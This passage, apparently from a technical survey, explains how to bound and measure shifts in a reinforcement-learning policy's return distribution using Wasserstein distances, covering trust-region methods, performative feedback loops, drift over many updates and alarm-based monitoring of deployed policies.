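If gaps shrink by a factor of 0.9 at each step, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the episode lasts. If they grow by a factor of 1.1, the bound soon exceeds the size of any building the robot could be in and becomes useless.

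The factor κ has two parts because a gap between states affects the next gap both directly and by making the policy choose different actions. Let L_S be the most that a unit gap between states can contribute directly to the next gap, L_A the most that a unit gap between actions can contribute, and K_π the most that the policy's action can change per unit change in state. Then κ = L_S + L_A K_π.

This sum can greatly overestimate the shift, because it counts every reaction as widening the gap. Suppose the next state is s + a and the policy corrects half of any error by choosing a = −0.5s. Each step then halves any existing gap, so changing the action by 0.01 at each step never moves the state by more than 0.02. But L_S = 1, L_A = 1 and K_π = 0.5, so κ = 1.5 and the bound after 50 steps is about 13 million. Many robots depend on this kind of correction to stay upright, so the bound may be useless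 even for a very stable robot.

*Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* gives a version for random dynamics and policies, with W2 as the distance between distributions of actions or next states. If κ = L_S + L_A K_π is below 1, the robot's state distribution converges to a unique long-run distribution from any starting point. The proof pairs the actions at two states by an optimal coupling, then pairs the next states in the same way, which shows that one step multiplies the W2 distance between any two state distributions by at most κ.

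The theorem is about a single fixed policy, but the same coupling can compare two. Let μ and μ′ be their long-run state distributions, and let their action distributions be at most δ apart in every state. One more step leaves both μ and μ′ unchanged, so by the triangle inequality

W2(μ, μ′) ≤ κ W2(μ, μ′) + L_A δ

and therefore W2(μ, μ′) ≤ L_A δ/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.9, L_A = 1 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.10, the limit in the first row of the table.

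When κ is 1 or more, the paper uses a weaker theorem. If the state space is compact (in ordinary coordinates, bounded and including its edges) and the dynamics are continuous, at least one long-run distribution exists, but there may be several. For example, a ball between two valleys can end up in either, and a tiny change in its initial push may decide which. Further conditions guarantee only one long-run distribution, but they don't limit how far it moves when the policy changes.

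### From actions to returns

The next step is to turn gaps between states into gaps between returns. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, do this for the expected return. They measure the distance between two state-action pairs by adding the distance between the states to the distance between the actions, and they assume four limits:

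- The reward changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between state-action pairs.
- The distribution of the next state changes by at most L_P per unit, in W1.
- The policy's action distribution changes by at most L_π per unit of distance between states, in W1.
- In any fixed state, the action distribution changes by at most L_θ per unit of parameter change, in W1.

If γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1, then the expected returns J and J′ satisfy

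|J − J′| ≤ L_R L_θ ‖θ − θ′‖ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)))

The product L_P(1 + L_π) is the earlier factor κ with L_P replacing both L_S and L_A. Because of the discount, κ only has to be below 1/γ, so gaps can grow a little from step to step as long as the weight on later rewards shrinks faster than the gaps grow.

L_θ is easy to find for a common kind of policy, in which the action is normally distributed with a fixed variance and a mean that is a weighted sum of state features. Changing the weights only shifts the mean, so L_θ is the length of the longest feature vector.

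The other constants can change the bound a lot. With L_R = 1, L_π = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an action change of 0.01 moves the expected return by at most 0.31 if L_P = 0.5, and by at most 1.8 if L_P = 0.7. If γ is 0.99 and L_P is 0.7, γκ is about 1.04, so the theorem gives no bound.

Pirotta and colleagues prove this only for the expected return, but the coupling argument extends it to the whole return distribution if the limits on the dynamics and the policy hold in W2. We run both policies from the same starting state, and at each step we draw the two actions, and then the two next states, from optimal couplings. The root-mean-square gap between the states follows the earlier recursion. If the reward is a fixed function of state and action, the reward gap at each step is at most L_R times the sum of the state gap and the action gap. Summing the discounted reward gaps gives the same right-hand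 side, now as a bound on W2(P_θ, P_θ′). The W2 conditions are stricter because W2 is never smaller than W1.

The analysis uses W1 rather than total variation because total variation ignores how close two different next states are, so most environments with deterministic dynamics would have no finite L_P. With W1, the distance between the next states can shrink along with the distance between the current ones.

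The same constants also limit how fast the gradient of the expected return changes, and the researchers used that limit to choose training steps that never lower the expected return. They tested this on a simple control problem with one state variable and one parameter, with γ = 0.9 and the less random of their policies. Training took 25,676 updates to get within 0.01 of the best parameter value when L_P was 0.3, and 65,605 when it was 0.7. An earlier method from the same group, which doesn't use the smoothness of the dynamics, took 114,164 and 66,381 updates, respectively. Using smoothness therefore reduced the number of updates by about 78% when L_P was 0.3 and gaps shrank quickly, but by only about 1% when L_P was 0.7 and they shrank more slowly.

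In another experiment, a simulated ship had to learn to turn from east to north. The parameter responsible for the turn grew during training, which made the policy react more sharply to the ship's position. As L_π rose, the condition came closer to failing and the permitted steps shrank. At the higher of two ship speeds, the earlier method produced a better policy. L_π has to be recomputed as the parameters change, because a value from the start of training can be too low by the end.

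Pirotta and colleagues call the condition γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1 the main drawback of their approach. They also leave open how to estimate the constants from data when they are unknown, as they usually are when the policy is a large network acting in a building full of people.

Another approach avoids tracking states. Suppose all the randomness in an episode comes from a list of random draws, so that the return is a function of the parameters and the draws. If, for every fixed list of draws, the return changes by at most K per unit of parameter change, then pairing episodes with the same draws gives W2 ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) also differentiates returns with respect to the parameters, in order to train a policy towards a target return distribution. It proves that the averages of cos(uR) and sin(uR), where R is the return, change by at most |u| times a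 constant per unit of parameter change. These averages, taken over all values of u, determine the return distribution. The bound is weaker for large values of u, which capture the distribution's fine detail.

### The local approximation

All these bounds cover the worst case. For a very small parameter change, it is often possible to approximate the actual shift instead.

Assume that every quantile of the return moves smoothly with the parameters. For a small change Δ with components Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the quantile at level u moves by about Σ Δ_i ∂_i F⁻¹(u), where ∂_i is the derivative with respect to the i-th parameter. Putting this into the quantile formula for W2 and multiplying out gives

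W2² ≈ Σ_i Σ_j Δ_i G_ij Δ_j

G_ij = ∫₀¹ ∂_i F⁻¹(u) ∂_j F⁻¹(u) du

In other words, squared W2 is approximately a quadratic form in the parameter change. There is also a version without quantiles. Differentiating F(F⁻¹(u)) = u shows that ∂_i F⁻¹ = −∂_i F/p, where p is the density of the returns, so

G_ij = ∫ ∂_i F(x) ∂_j F(x) / p(x) dx

When outcomes have several dimensions, a velocity field replaces the moving quantiles. Many velocity fields produce the same change in the density, and G comes from the one with the smallest average squared speed.

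Suppose the returns are normal, and increasing a single parameter by one unit would raise the mean by 30 and the standard deviation by 40. Then G = 30² + 40² = 2,500, so W2 is about 50 times the parameter change. A change of 0.02 gives a W2 of about 1.

With several parameters, the shift in returns depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. Suppose every return rises by 3 per unit increase in one parameter and falls by 3 per unit increase in another. Increasing both by 0.07 leaves the returns unchanged, while increasing the first by 0.07 and decreasing the second by 0.07 raises every return by 0.42. Both parameter changes have the same length, so an alarm based on length alone could not distinguish them.

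KL divergence also has a local quadratic form, which training methods use for natural-gradient updates, but it does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

To estimate G for one parameter, engineers can run the policy with that parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, sort the returns from each setting, and divide the differences between the sorted returns by the gap between the two parameter values. If the gap is too small, sampling noise hides the shift. For returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, two batches of 10,000 episodes from an unchanged policy differ by about 0.006 in W2. If the sensitivity is 1 and the two parameter values differ by 0.001, this noise is about six times the shift. Repeating the estimate for each of a million weights would be impractical, but an engineer considering one particular update only needs to measure the shift in that update's direction.

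### Where W2 has no finite sensitivity

The formula for G divides by the density p(x), so the approximation fails if an update moves probability across a range of returns that never occur. Safety data often have such a gap between the returns from crashes and ordinary returns.

Suppose a policy's episodes return either 100 or 0, and an update raises the probability of a 0 by δ. By the earlier formula for rare events, W1 = Dδ and W2 = D√δ, where D = 100 is the gap between the two returns. If the policy's parameter is the probability of a 0, δ is also the size of the parameter change.

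| Parameter change δ | W1 | W1/δ | W2 | W2/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

W1 has a sensitivity of 100. For W2, the ratio of the outcome shift to the parameter change grows without limit as the change gets smaller, so no finite K bounds it. The W2 shift still goes to zero, but much more slowly than the parameter change.

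This is consistent with the W2 bound from the coupling argument, because the policy here violates one of that bound's conditions. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the main road otherwise. This probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in θ, so the W1 distance between the action distributions has a finite sensitivity. The W2 distance does not, because the two actions are a fixed distance apart and W2 therefore grows with the square root of the probability that moves. The same is true of almost every policy that chooses from a discrete set of actions. If the shortcut always returns 0 and the main road always returns 100, W1 between the returns is at most 25|θ − θ′|, while the best general bound on W2 is 50√|θ − θ′|.

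A weaker guarantee survives. If all returns lie within a range of length B, then no squared difference is larger than B times the difference itself, so W2² ≤ B × W1. If W1 has sensitivity K, then

W2 ≤ √(B K ‖θ − θ′‖)

With B = 200 and K = 50, a parameter change of 0.0001 can shift the returns by up to 1 in W2. Halving this limit requires cutting the parameter change to a quarter of its size.

The square root also provides a useful check on an update that looks worrying. In a simulator, apply only half of the parameter change and measure W2 again. If the quantiles move smoothly, W2 falls to about half. If probability is jumping between separate outcomes, W2 only falls to about 71% of its earlier value. (The batches have to be large enough for sampling noise not to hide the difference.)

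Sometimes even W1 has no finite sensitivity. For example, a robot might always start at the same spot and drive past an open stairwell along the same line. As long as the line misses the edge, small changes in steering don't affect the outcome. Once it crosses the edge, every episode ends at the bottom of the stairs, and both W1 and W2 jump from zero to D. If the starting spot varies smoothly, a slight change in steering sends only a few more episodes over the edge. W1 then grows in proportion to the change, and W2 grows in proportion to the square root of the change.

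### When deployment changes the data

So far, the policy has changed the agent's actions while the rules of the environment have stayed the same. But sometimes people respond to the policy itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect in predictive models. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

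They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Their main assumption limits how quickly it changes:

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

This is the same kind of guarantee as before, but it uses W1 instead of W2 and includes the world's reaction. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) checks the condition for normal data with mean εθ and a fixed spread. Adding ε(θ′ − θ) to every data point from the first distribution produces the second. This pairing moves every point by ε times the size of the parameter change, so neither W1 nor W2 can be larger than that.

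Perdomo and colleagues use a similar response in a simulation of credit scoring with real loan data. Each applicant changes some features, such as the number of open credit lines, by −ε times the model's weights for those features. All applicants make the same adjustment, so W1 and W2 have the same sensitivity.

Another of their examples, a coin whose probability of heads depends partly on the model's prediction, satisfies the W1 condition but has no finite sensitivity in W2. If a parameter change of size δ moves the probability by εδ, then W1 is εδ and W2 is √(εδ). Replacing W1 with W2 in their definition would therefore exclude their introductory example. Their proofs only need to limit how much the averages of smooth functions can change, and W1 is enough for that.

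Suppose the bank repeatedly fits a new model to the data the last one produced. The value of ε determines whether this process converges. Let β be an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the model or the data, and let c be the minimum curvature of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/c. If ε < c/β, retraining therefore converges to a stable model, which is the best model for the data it produces.

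For example, suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and deploying it makes the true average 1 + εθ. If the loss is half the squared error, β and c are both 1, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining with ε = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and θ approaches 2. With ε = 1.5, it gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and θ grows without limit.

If D(θ) changes discontinuously with θ, there may be no stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 when it is ½ or more, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

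*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that randomising avoids this problem by using a mixture, which picks a model at random from a set each time. It proves that any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight produces a stable mixture, for any D(θ), including one that jumps. In the example, a mixture that predicts 0.499 half of the time and 0.5 the other half is almost stable. Its average squared error is 0.2505, and no single fixed prediction could have scored below 0.25 on the same data.

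The stability of this mixture is little help to an engineer who wants to know how outcomes will shift. The mixture is stable in the sense that retraining would gain almost nothing. But each switch between its two predictions, which differ by only 0.001, moves the data between 1 and 0, the largest possible shift in the outcome distribution.

Randomising isn't necessary when outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that if εβ ≤ c, the average of the models in a suitable stable mixture is itself a stable model, with about the same margin of error. In the jumping example, no finite ε exists, and averaging fails because the average prediction, 0.4995, makes the true value 1 every time.

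Nobody can confirm a finite ε by deploying models. An engineer can deploy two models and divide the W1 distance between the resulting data by the length of the parameter change. Apart from sampling error, ε is at least as large as this ratio, but another pair of models might give a much higher one.

### Policies that change their environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps, where both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the policy. For example, a recommender system can change how its users behave, and a self-driving car can change how pedestrians cross the road.

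Although the work builds on *Performative Prediction*, its sensitivity condition isn't a Wasserstein condition. Let d and d′ be the occupancy measures of two policies, here without the factor 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1/(1 − γ). With r_d and P_d for the rewards and transition probabilities that result from d, Mandal and colleagues assume that

‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖₂

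These norms compare lists of numbers entry by entry, so, like total variation, they don't account for how far apart states are. A W2 bound on the outcome shift would need further assumptions about the distances between outcomes.

To make repeated retraining converge, they subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of d from the agent's objective. They prove convergence if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

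where S is the number of states. This is very demanding. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be about 2 million. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while with two actions the penalty is always at least 5 million. The penalty would overwhelm the task. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller λ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

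A stable policy may also be worse than another available one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy picks a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always picking b is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Picking a with probability ¼ raises the reward for b and gives an average reward of ½ + ε/8 per step.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead of a stable one. They keep a sensitivity condition, now measured per unit of change in the policy's action probabilities. They also require the environment's reactions to have smooth derivatives and every policy to visit every state reasonably often, which is a problem if the agent should avoid some states. The objective includes a bonus for randomness, which must be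 strong enough compared with the environment's reactions. Under these conditions, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. It estimates the gradient by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment that it causes, so it needs many deployments.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) argues that the sensitivity condition is hard to verify and fails when other agents switch abruptly to their best reply. It distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. For local stability, improvements count only at the states that the deployed policies visit, and are weighted by how often the policies visit them.

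Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can reach local stability with no assumption about how the environment responds, even if it responds in jumps. Global stability is harder to reach, which the paper shows with a chain of states that leads to two final states, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. A locally stable mixture exists in this example, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

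For global stability, Mandal replaces the sensitivity condition with a limit ε_P on the total range over which transition probabilities can vary, though they may change abruptly within that range. The algorithm then gets within a constant times γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability. No algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than another constant times γε_P/(1 − γ) when the learner only observes episodes from its own policies. Both bounds are proportional to ε_P, but for γ = 0.9 they differ by a factor of 100, ignoring constants, so the size of the unavoidable gap is still uncertain.

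Of these results, those with weaker assumptions are less useful for predicting the outcome shift. A sensitivity condition limits how far the environment can move after a small update. Without that condition, the environment can change completely even if local stability holds.

### What single updates do to returns

Experiments with trained agents suggest that parameter distance is a poor predictor of the shift in outcomes. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied many alternative single updates to each of a set of policies for simulated control tasks and recorded the returns of the resulting policies. Different updates to the same policy could lead to a wide range of returns. Policies with similar returns also differed in how often an update made them fail. The study did not measure Wasserstein distances.

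Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer followed a similar design in the Walker2D experiment described at the start, and also used statistics such as the standard deviation. Their figures allow a rough lower bound on W2. If all of the spread came from the choice of training batch, two independent updates of the same PPO policy would typically differ in mean return by √2 × 799, or about 1,130. W2 is never smaller than the difference in means, so the shift between the two updated policies would be at least that large. For the variant that penalizes heavy tails, the figure is about 277. Some of the spread may come from randomness in the environment, which would lower both numbers.

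Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues used a Wasserstein distance, W1 between occupancy measures, to compare the length of a training path with the direct distance between its ends. We can make the same comparison with W2 between return distributions. Suppose each of 100 updates shifts every return by 1 point. If all the shifts go the same way, the last policy is 100 points from the first. If each goes up or down at random, the typical distance is about 10, and if they alternate, it is zero. The path length is 100 in every case, so engineers who only compare each policy with the previous one can't tell these cases apart.

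## Limiting how far a training update may change behaviour

Engineers can also limit the shift while the agent is learning. Many training algorithms restrict each update to a trust region, which means they look for the policy that most improves the objective among those within a set distance of the current one. The choice of distance determines which changes this protects against, and most methods measure the change in actions, not in outcomes.

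### Why training algorithms limit their steps

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy from s onwards. Let n(s) be the expected number of visits to state s per episode under the current policy π. To judge a new policy π′, an algorithm can use the estimate

L(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s n(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a)

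where J(π) is the current expected return. Replacing n(s) with the new policy's own visits n′(s) would give the exact expected return J(π′). But the data come from the old policy, so the algorithm doesn't know n′(s). The estimate is reliable only while both policies visit similar states, and the trust region is there to keep them similar.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Zhu and colleagues point out that the proof behind TRPO uses the largest KL divergence in any state, so the average limit is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the return never falls. PPO instead clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities in its objective, which removes an incentive for large changes but puts no hard bound on them.

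### Limits on actions and limits on behaviour

A Wasserstein distance can replace KL in a limit on actions:

maximise L(π′), subject to: average over s of W(π(· | s), π′(· | s)) ≤ ε

Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, slightly adjusting a robot arm's movement counts as a smaller change than reversing it, even if both move the same amount of probability.

The alternative is to limit behaviour. With P_θ′ and P_ref as the distributions of a behaviour embedding under the new policy and a reference policy, the objective is

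maximise J(θ′) − λ W(P_θ′, P_ref)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If the embedding is the return and W is W2, this penalises the outcome shift itself.

Limits on actions are easier to check, because the algorithm can use states it has already recorded. To check a limit on behaviour, the algorithm needs episodes from the new policy, or logs that cover what that policy does.

### Behaviour-Guided Policy Gradient

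In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, the later version of their preprint, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) turn the behaviour objective into a training algorithm. To avoid searching over couplings, they use an equivalent definition of W1 as the largest difference in average score between two distributions, over all scoring functions whose values at any points x and y differ by at most d(x, y).

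The walking robot's returns were 10, 10, 10 and 10 under the old policy and 10, 10, 10 and 2 under the new one. If a return of x scores −x, the average score is −10 under the old policy and −8 under the new one. The difference of 2 is W1. The bad episode scores 8 points higher than the others, so subtracting λ times the score from the training objective lowers that episode's value by 8λ relative to the others. The same scoring function therefore measures the shift and penalises the episode that caused it.

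For other costs, including the squared distances of W2, the method uses a pair of scoring functions. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, record its episodes and estimate the advantages.
2. Start a candidate policy from the current parameters, and compute behaviour embeddings for both policies.
3. Fit the scoring functions to the two sets of embeddings, using a smoothed version of the distance.
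4. Hold the scoring functions fixed and adjust the candidate's parameters to increase its estimated advantage minus λ times the distance.
5. Alternate between fitting the functions and adjusting the candidate, then make the candidate the current policy.

The method has a guarantee for one particular embedding, the number of visits to each state, with the sum of absolute differences as the ground metric. If W1 between the two policies' visit counts is at most δ, and no advantage is larger than M in absolute value, then

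J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − δM

This follows because J(π′) and L(π′) differ only in n′(s) and n(s), whose total difference is at most W1. If the estimated gain is 5 points and M is 3, a W1 of 1 guarantees a gain of at least 2, while a W1 of 2 allows a loss of up to 1. An algorithm that exactly maximised L(π′) − M × W1 could never lower the expected return, because keeping the old policy achieves J(π). Exact maximisation requires the true advantages, but training only has estimates of them.

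In their experiments, Pacchiano and colleagues used a different embedding, the sequence of actions, which let them write the distance as the average, over states, of the distance between action distributions. They therefore tested a limit on how much actions may change, which the guarantee for visit counts doesn't cover. On six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, the method earned higher returns than TRPO with KL and than training with no trust region. They list three penalty strengths for their own method but only one KL limit, 0.01, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

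### Moving probability between actions

*Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) solves the action-level problem for both continuous and discrete actions. Its constraint limits the average squared W2 if the probability moved from one action to another is weighted by the squared distance between them.

Choosing a whole new policy looks like a huge optimisation problem, but they reduce it to finding one number, a price λ per unit of transport cost:

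minimise over λ ≥ 0: λε + average of max over a′ of [A(s, a′) − λ c(a, a′)]

Here s and a come from the old policy. At the optimal penalty weight, each piece of probability moves to the action with the highest advantage after subtracting the weighted transport penalty.

Suppose there is one state, and the old policy always takes action 0. Actions 0, 1 and 2 have advantages 0, 3 and 4, and the limit ε is 0.5. The table shows each action's advantage minus its squared distance from action 0.

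| Price λ | Stay at 0 | Move to 1 | Move to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −16 |

With a penalty of 1 per unit of movement, all the probability moves to action 1. This is a total movement of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. With a penalty of 5, nothing moves. At the right penalty, 3, staying and moving to action 1 are equally good, so the policy can split its probability between them. Moving half of it reaches the limit exactly and gains 1.5.

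With exact advantages, this update can't lower the expected return. It moves probability only where the gain in advantage is at least as large as the transport cost, so the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state it could visit. The average constraint alone doesn't guarantee this. If the estimated advantages are wrong by up to e, the bound on the return worsens by 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1. A neural network also only approximates the exact solution, which adds an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

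Terpin and colleagues tested the method on two discrete tasks and four continuous ones, with ten runs each. It generally reached higher final returns with less variation between runs, though it sometimes learned more slowly. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the improvement was more than 50%. They describe its performance across the continuous tasks as in line with the best alternative.

Song and colleagues (2023), whose work Zhu and colleagues describe, had already derived a similar update for finite sets of actions, using either W1 or a smoothed version. Their guarantee also requires exact advantages and weakens by the same 2e/(1 − γ) when the estimates are wrong. They prove convergence to the best policy in small problems where the starting distribution covers every state and rewards are never negative. But the proof requires the penalty on policy changes to shrink to zero, so the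 trust region eventually stops restraining the policy.

Their update doesn't split probability between equally good actions, so in the example it would have to move all of the probability or none of it. Terpin and colleagues found that 72% of such updates broke the trust-region limit on Taxi, a small grid task. Anyone who relies on such a limit should therefore measure the distance after each update.

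### Natural gradients and newer methods

A natural gradient builds the distance into the direction of the update, using the earlier local approximation of squared W2, ΔᵀGΔ for a small parameter change Δ. If g is the gradient of the expected return, the algorithm maximises

gᵀΔ − ΔᵀGΔ/(2η)

which gives Δ = ηG⁻¹g, where η sets the step size. Suppose two parameters have equal gradients, but a unit change in one moves the actions by 1 and a unit change in the other moves them by 10. If their effects don't overlap, G has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, and the update changes the second parameter a hundred times less than the first.

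Moskovitz and colleagues (2021) use the natural gradient with a matrix based on W2 instead of the usual one based on KL. According to *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, they estimate the geometry with kernels, which are functions that measure similarity between samples. In tests by Terpin and colleagues, the price-based update outperformed this method. The natural gradient also depends on the local approximation, which fails when a small change makes outcomes change abruptly.

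In *Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, Pfau, Davies and colleagues (2025) instead sample actions and find the direction in which a small change to each one would raise the expected return. They then shift the policy's probability in those directions. For example, if actions are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an action a has value −a²/2, both the mean and the standard deviation move towards 0. Song and colleagues also use the name Wasserstein Policy Optimization for one of their methods.

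W2 determines only the direction of this update. Pfau and colleagues limit its size by adding a KL penalty between the current policy and an earlier version. Without the penalty, the policy settled on a single action in each state too early and failed to learn, especially in a simulated nuclear fusion task. They acknowledge that a Wasserstein penalty would be more mathematically consistent, but KL worked well in practice. With this KL penalty, the method was comparable to leading alternatives on most of the simulated control tasks and earned slightly more reward than the established method on the fusion task. These results are therefore not evidence for a Wasserstein trust region.

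*Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* penalises W2 directly. In each state, it maximises the expected value of the action plus a bonus for randomness, minus the squared W2 distance between the old and new policies divided by 2η. The algorithm first shifts the actions towards higher value and then adds Gaussian noise. To avoid solving a transport problem, it gives both policies the same random input and penalises the squared distance between their actions. As with pairing episodes by seed, this can overestimate W2, but the paper proves that the update is the same as with the exact W2 penalty if the policy class is flexible enough.

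Under assumptions that include bounded rewards and actions, a measure of the remaining gap to the best policy shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each update. This measure can reach zero only if the action values are exact. With estimated values, an error remains, but that error doesn't accumulate across updates.

On six simulated robot tasks, the version with normally distributed actions performed about as well as a strong standard algorithm, and a version with more flexible action distributions did better on nearly all of them. Pfau and colleagues' method was unstable on two tasks and failed on a third. That comparison used a public implementation, which they say differs from the one they used in their own experiments, although they saw similar results with it on other tasks.

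Na and colleagues (2026) apply Wasserstein penalties to language models in a method called Wasserstein Policy Regularisation. A language model's action is the next token, a word or part of a word. KL treats a switch from "big" to "large" like a switch from "big" to "not", whereas a Wasserstein penalty with suitable distances between tokens can penalise the first switch less. But those distances may also place "10" close to "100", and confusing the two in a medical dose could be fatal.

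### A car at the edge of a cliff

Suppose a car drives parallel to a cliff, one metre from the edge. After an update, it heads 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) towards the edge, so the W2 distance between the old and new actions is 0.1. After ten metres, the car has moved a metre sideways and goes over. If "safe" and "fallen" are 100 apart, the W2 distance between the old and new outcomes is 100, a thousand times the distance between the actions.

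Averaging over states makes the change even harder to detect. If the car spends 1% of its time beside the cliff and drives as before everywhere else, the average W2 between actions is only 0.001. A limit of 0.01 on this average would allow a steering change ten times as large. The advantage estimates may not prevent this either, because the old policy's data contain no falls.

Terpin and colleagues argue for action distances with an example from CliffWalking, a grid task. They compare the best policy with one that differs in a single state, where one policy goes down and the other goes right. The KL divergence between the two is infinite, so TRPO could never get from the flawed policy to the best one, however large its trust region. The transport distance is finite and can be small, so their method can correct the mistake. This is an advantage for learning, but the distance is symmetric,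 so a limit that allows one update to correct the mistake also allows one update to introduce it.

A limit on outcomes restricts falls directly. If the old policy never falls, then by the earlier formula for rare events, a limit of 5 allows the new policy at most one fall in 400 trips. To be 95% confident that the new policy meets this limit, engineers would need about 1,200 trips without a fall, by the earlier 3/n rule. They would have to repeat this test for every update, preferably in a simulator.

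A less demanding option is to choose states near a cliff edge and strictly limit steering changes in those states alone. This works with any of the action distances, but only at cliffs that someone has identified in advance.

### Drift over many updates

All of these methods usually limit the change between successive policies, but not the total change over training. By the triangle inequality, 100 updates of at most 0.1 each can move the policy by up to 10.

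In the cliff example, this could happen with a limit on outcomes. If each update may shift outcomes by at most 5, the first can raise the share of trips that end in a fall from 0 to 0.25%, the second to 0.5%, and so on. After 100 updates, a quarter of trips could end in a fall, even though each update stayed within the limit.

The remedy is to measure the distance from a fixed reference policy, such as the last version that engineers tested thoroughly. If training keeps the outcome distribution within a 2-Wasserstein distance of 5 from that of a reference policy that never falls, the share of falls can't exceed one in 400, however many updates follow. Pacchiano and colleagues' behaviour objective allows any reference distribution, including a fixed one, but their trust-region experiments used the previous policy.

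Penalising distance from a fixed reference policy, instead of from the previous policy, slows improvement and may stop it. Suppose moving the policy a distance x in a useful direction raises the return by x, and the penalty is 5x². The best step is then 0.1. If the algorithm measures x from the previous policy, it can repeat this step, and 100 updates raise the return by 10. With a fixed reference, the first update raises the return by 0.1 and later updates leave the policy where it is.

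A limit on the return distribution has the same drawback, because a policy that must stay within a distance of 5 from the reference can't raise its average return by more than 5 points. It makes more sense to apply the fixed limit to safety failures, such as falls or broken pots, and leave the return unrestricted.

Engineers can use both kinds of limit together. A small limit on each update keeps the advantage estimates useful, while a limit on the distance from a fixed reference policy restricts the total change in behaviour. When the second limit starts to prevent useful learning, engineers can test the current policy and make it the new reference. Each new reference allows the same amount of change again, so with a limit of 2, five replacements could let the policy move by 12 in total, with a test at each replacement.

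## Monitoring a deployed policy and interpreting an alarm

The outcome distribution of a deployed policy can keep changing as engineers install further updates, camera lenses get dirty, and hospitals polish their floors. A monitor compares recent episodes with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the W2 distance between their outcomes reaches a threshold.

### Setting up the monitor

Engineers have five things to do before the policy goes into service:

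1. Fix a reference sample of outcomes from the last version that passed thorough testing.
2. Choose the window, which is the number of recent episodes in each comparison, and how often to compare.
3. Set the threshold using data from periods without a change.
4. Correct the threshold for repeated checks.
5. Decide what each alarm will trigger.

The reference has to cover ordinary variation. If it comes only from quiet weekends, the first busy Monday will look like a fault. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) monitored the rewards of trained agents in simulators. They used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, but 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

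A short window reacts quickly to a large fault because episodes from before the fault soon drop out of it, while a long window averages out more noise and can therefore reveal smaller faults. Greenberg and Mannor ran both at once on HalfCheetah, with windows of 5 and 50 episodes. When they raised the penalty for using the motors by 30%, the short window raised an alarm quickly, but a 10% increase showed up only in the long window.

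Repeated checks make a false alarm much more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 14 independent daily checks have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of at least one. Checks on overlapping windows aren't independent because they share most of their episodes, so the chance is lower but hard to calculate.

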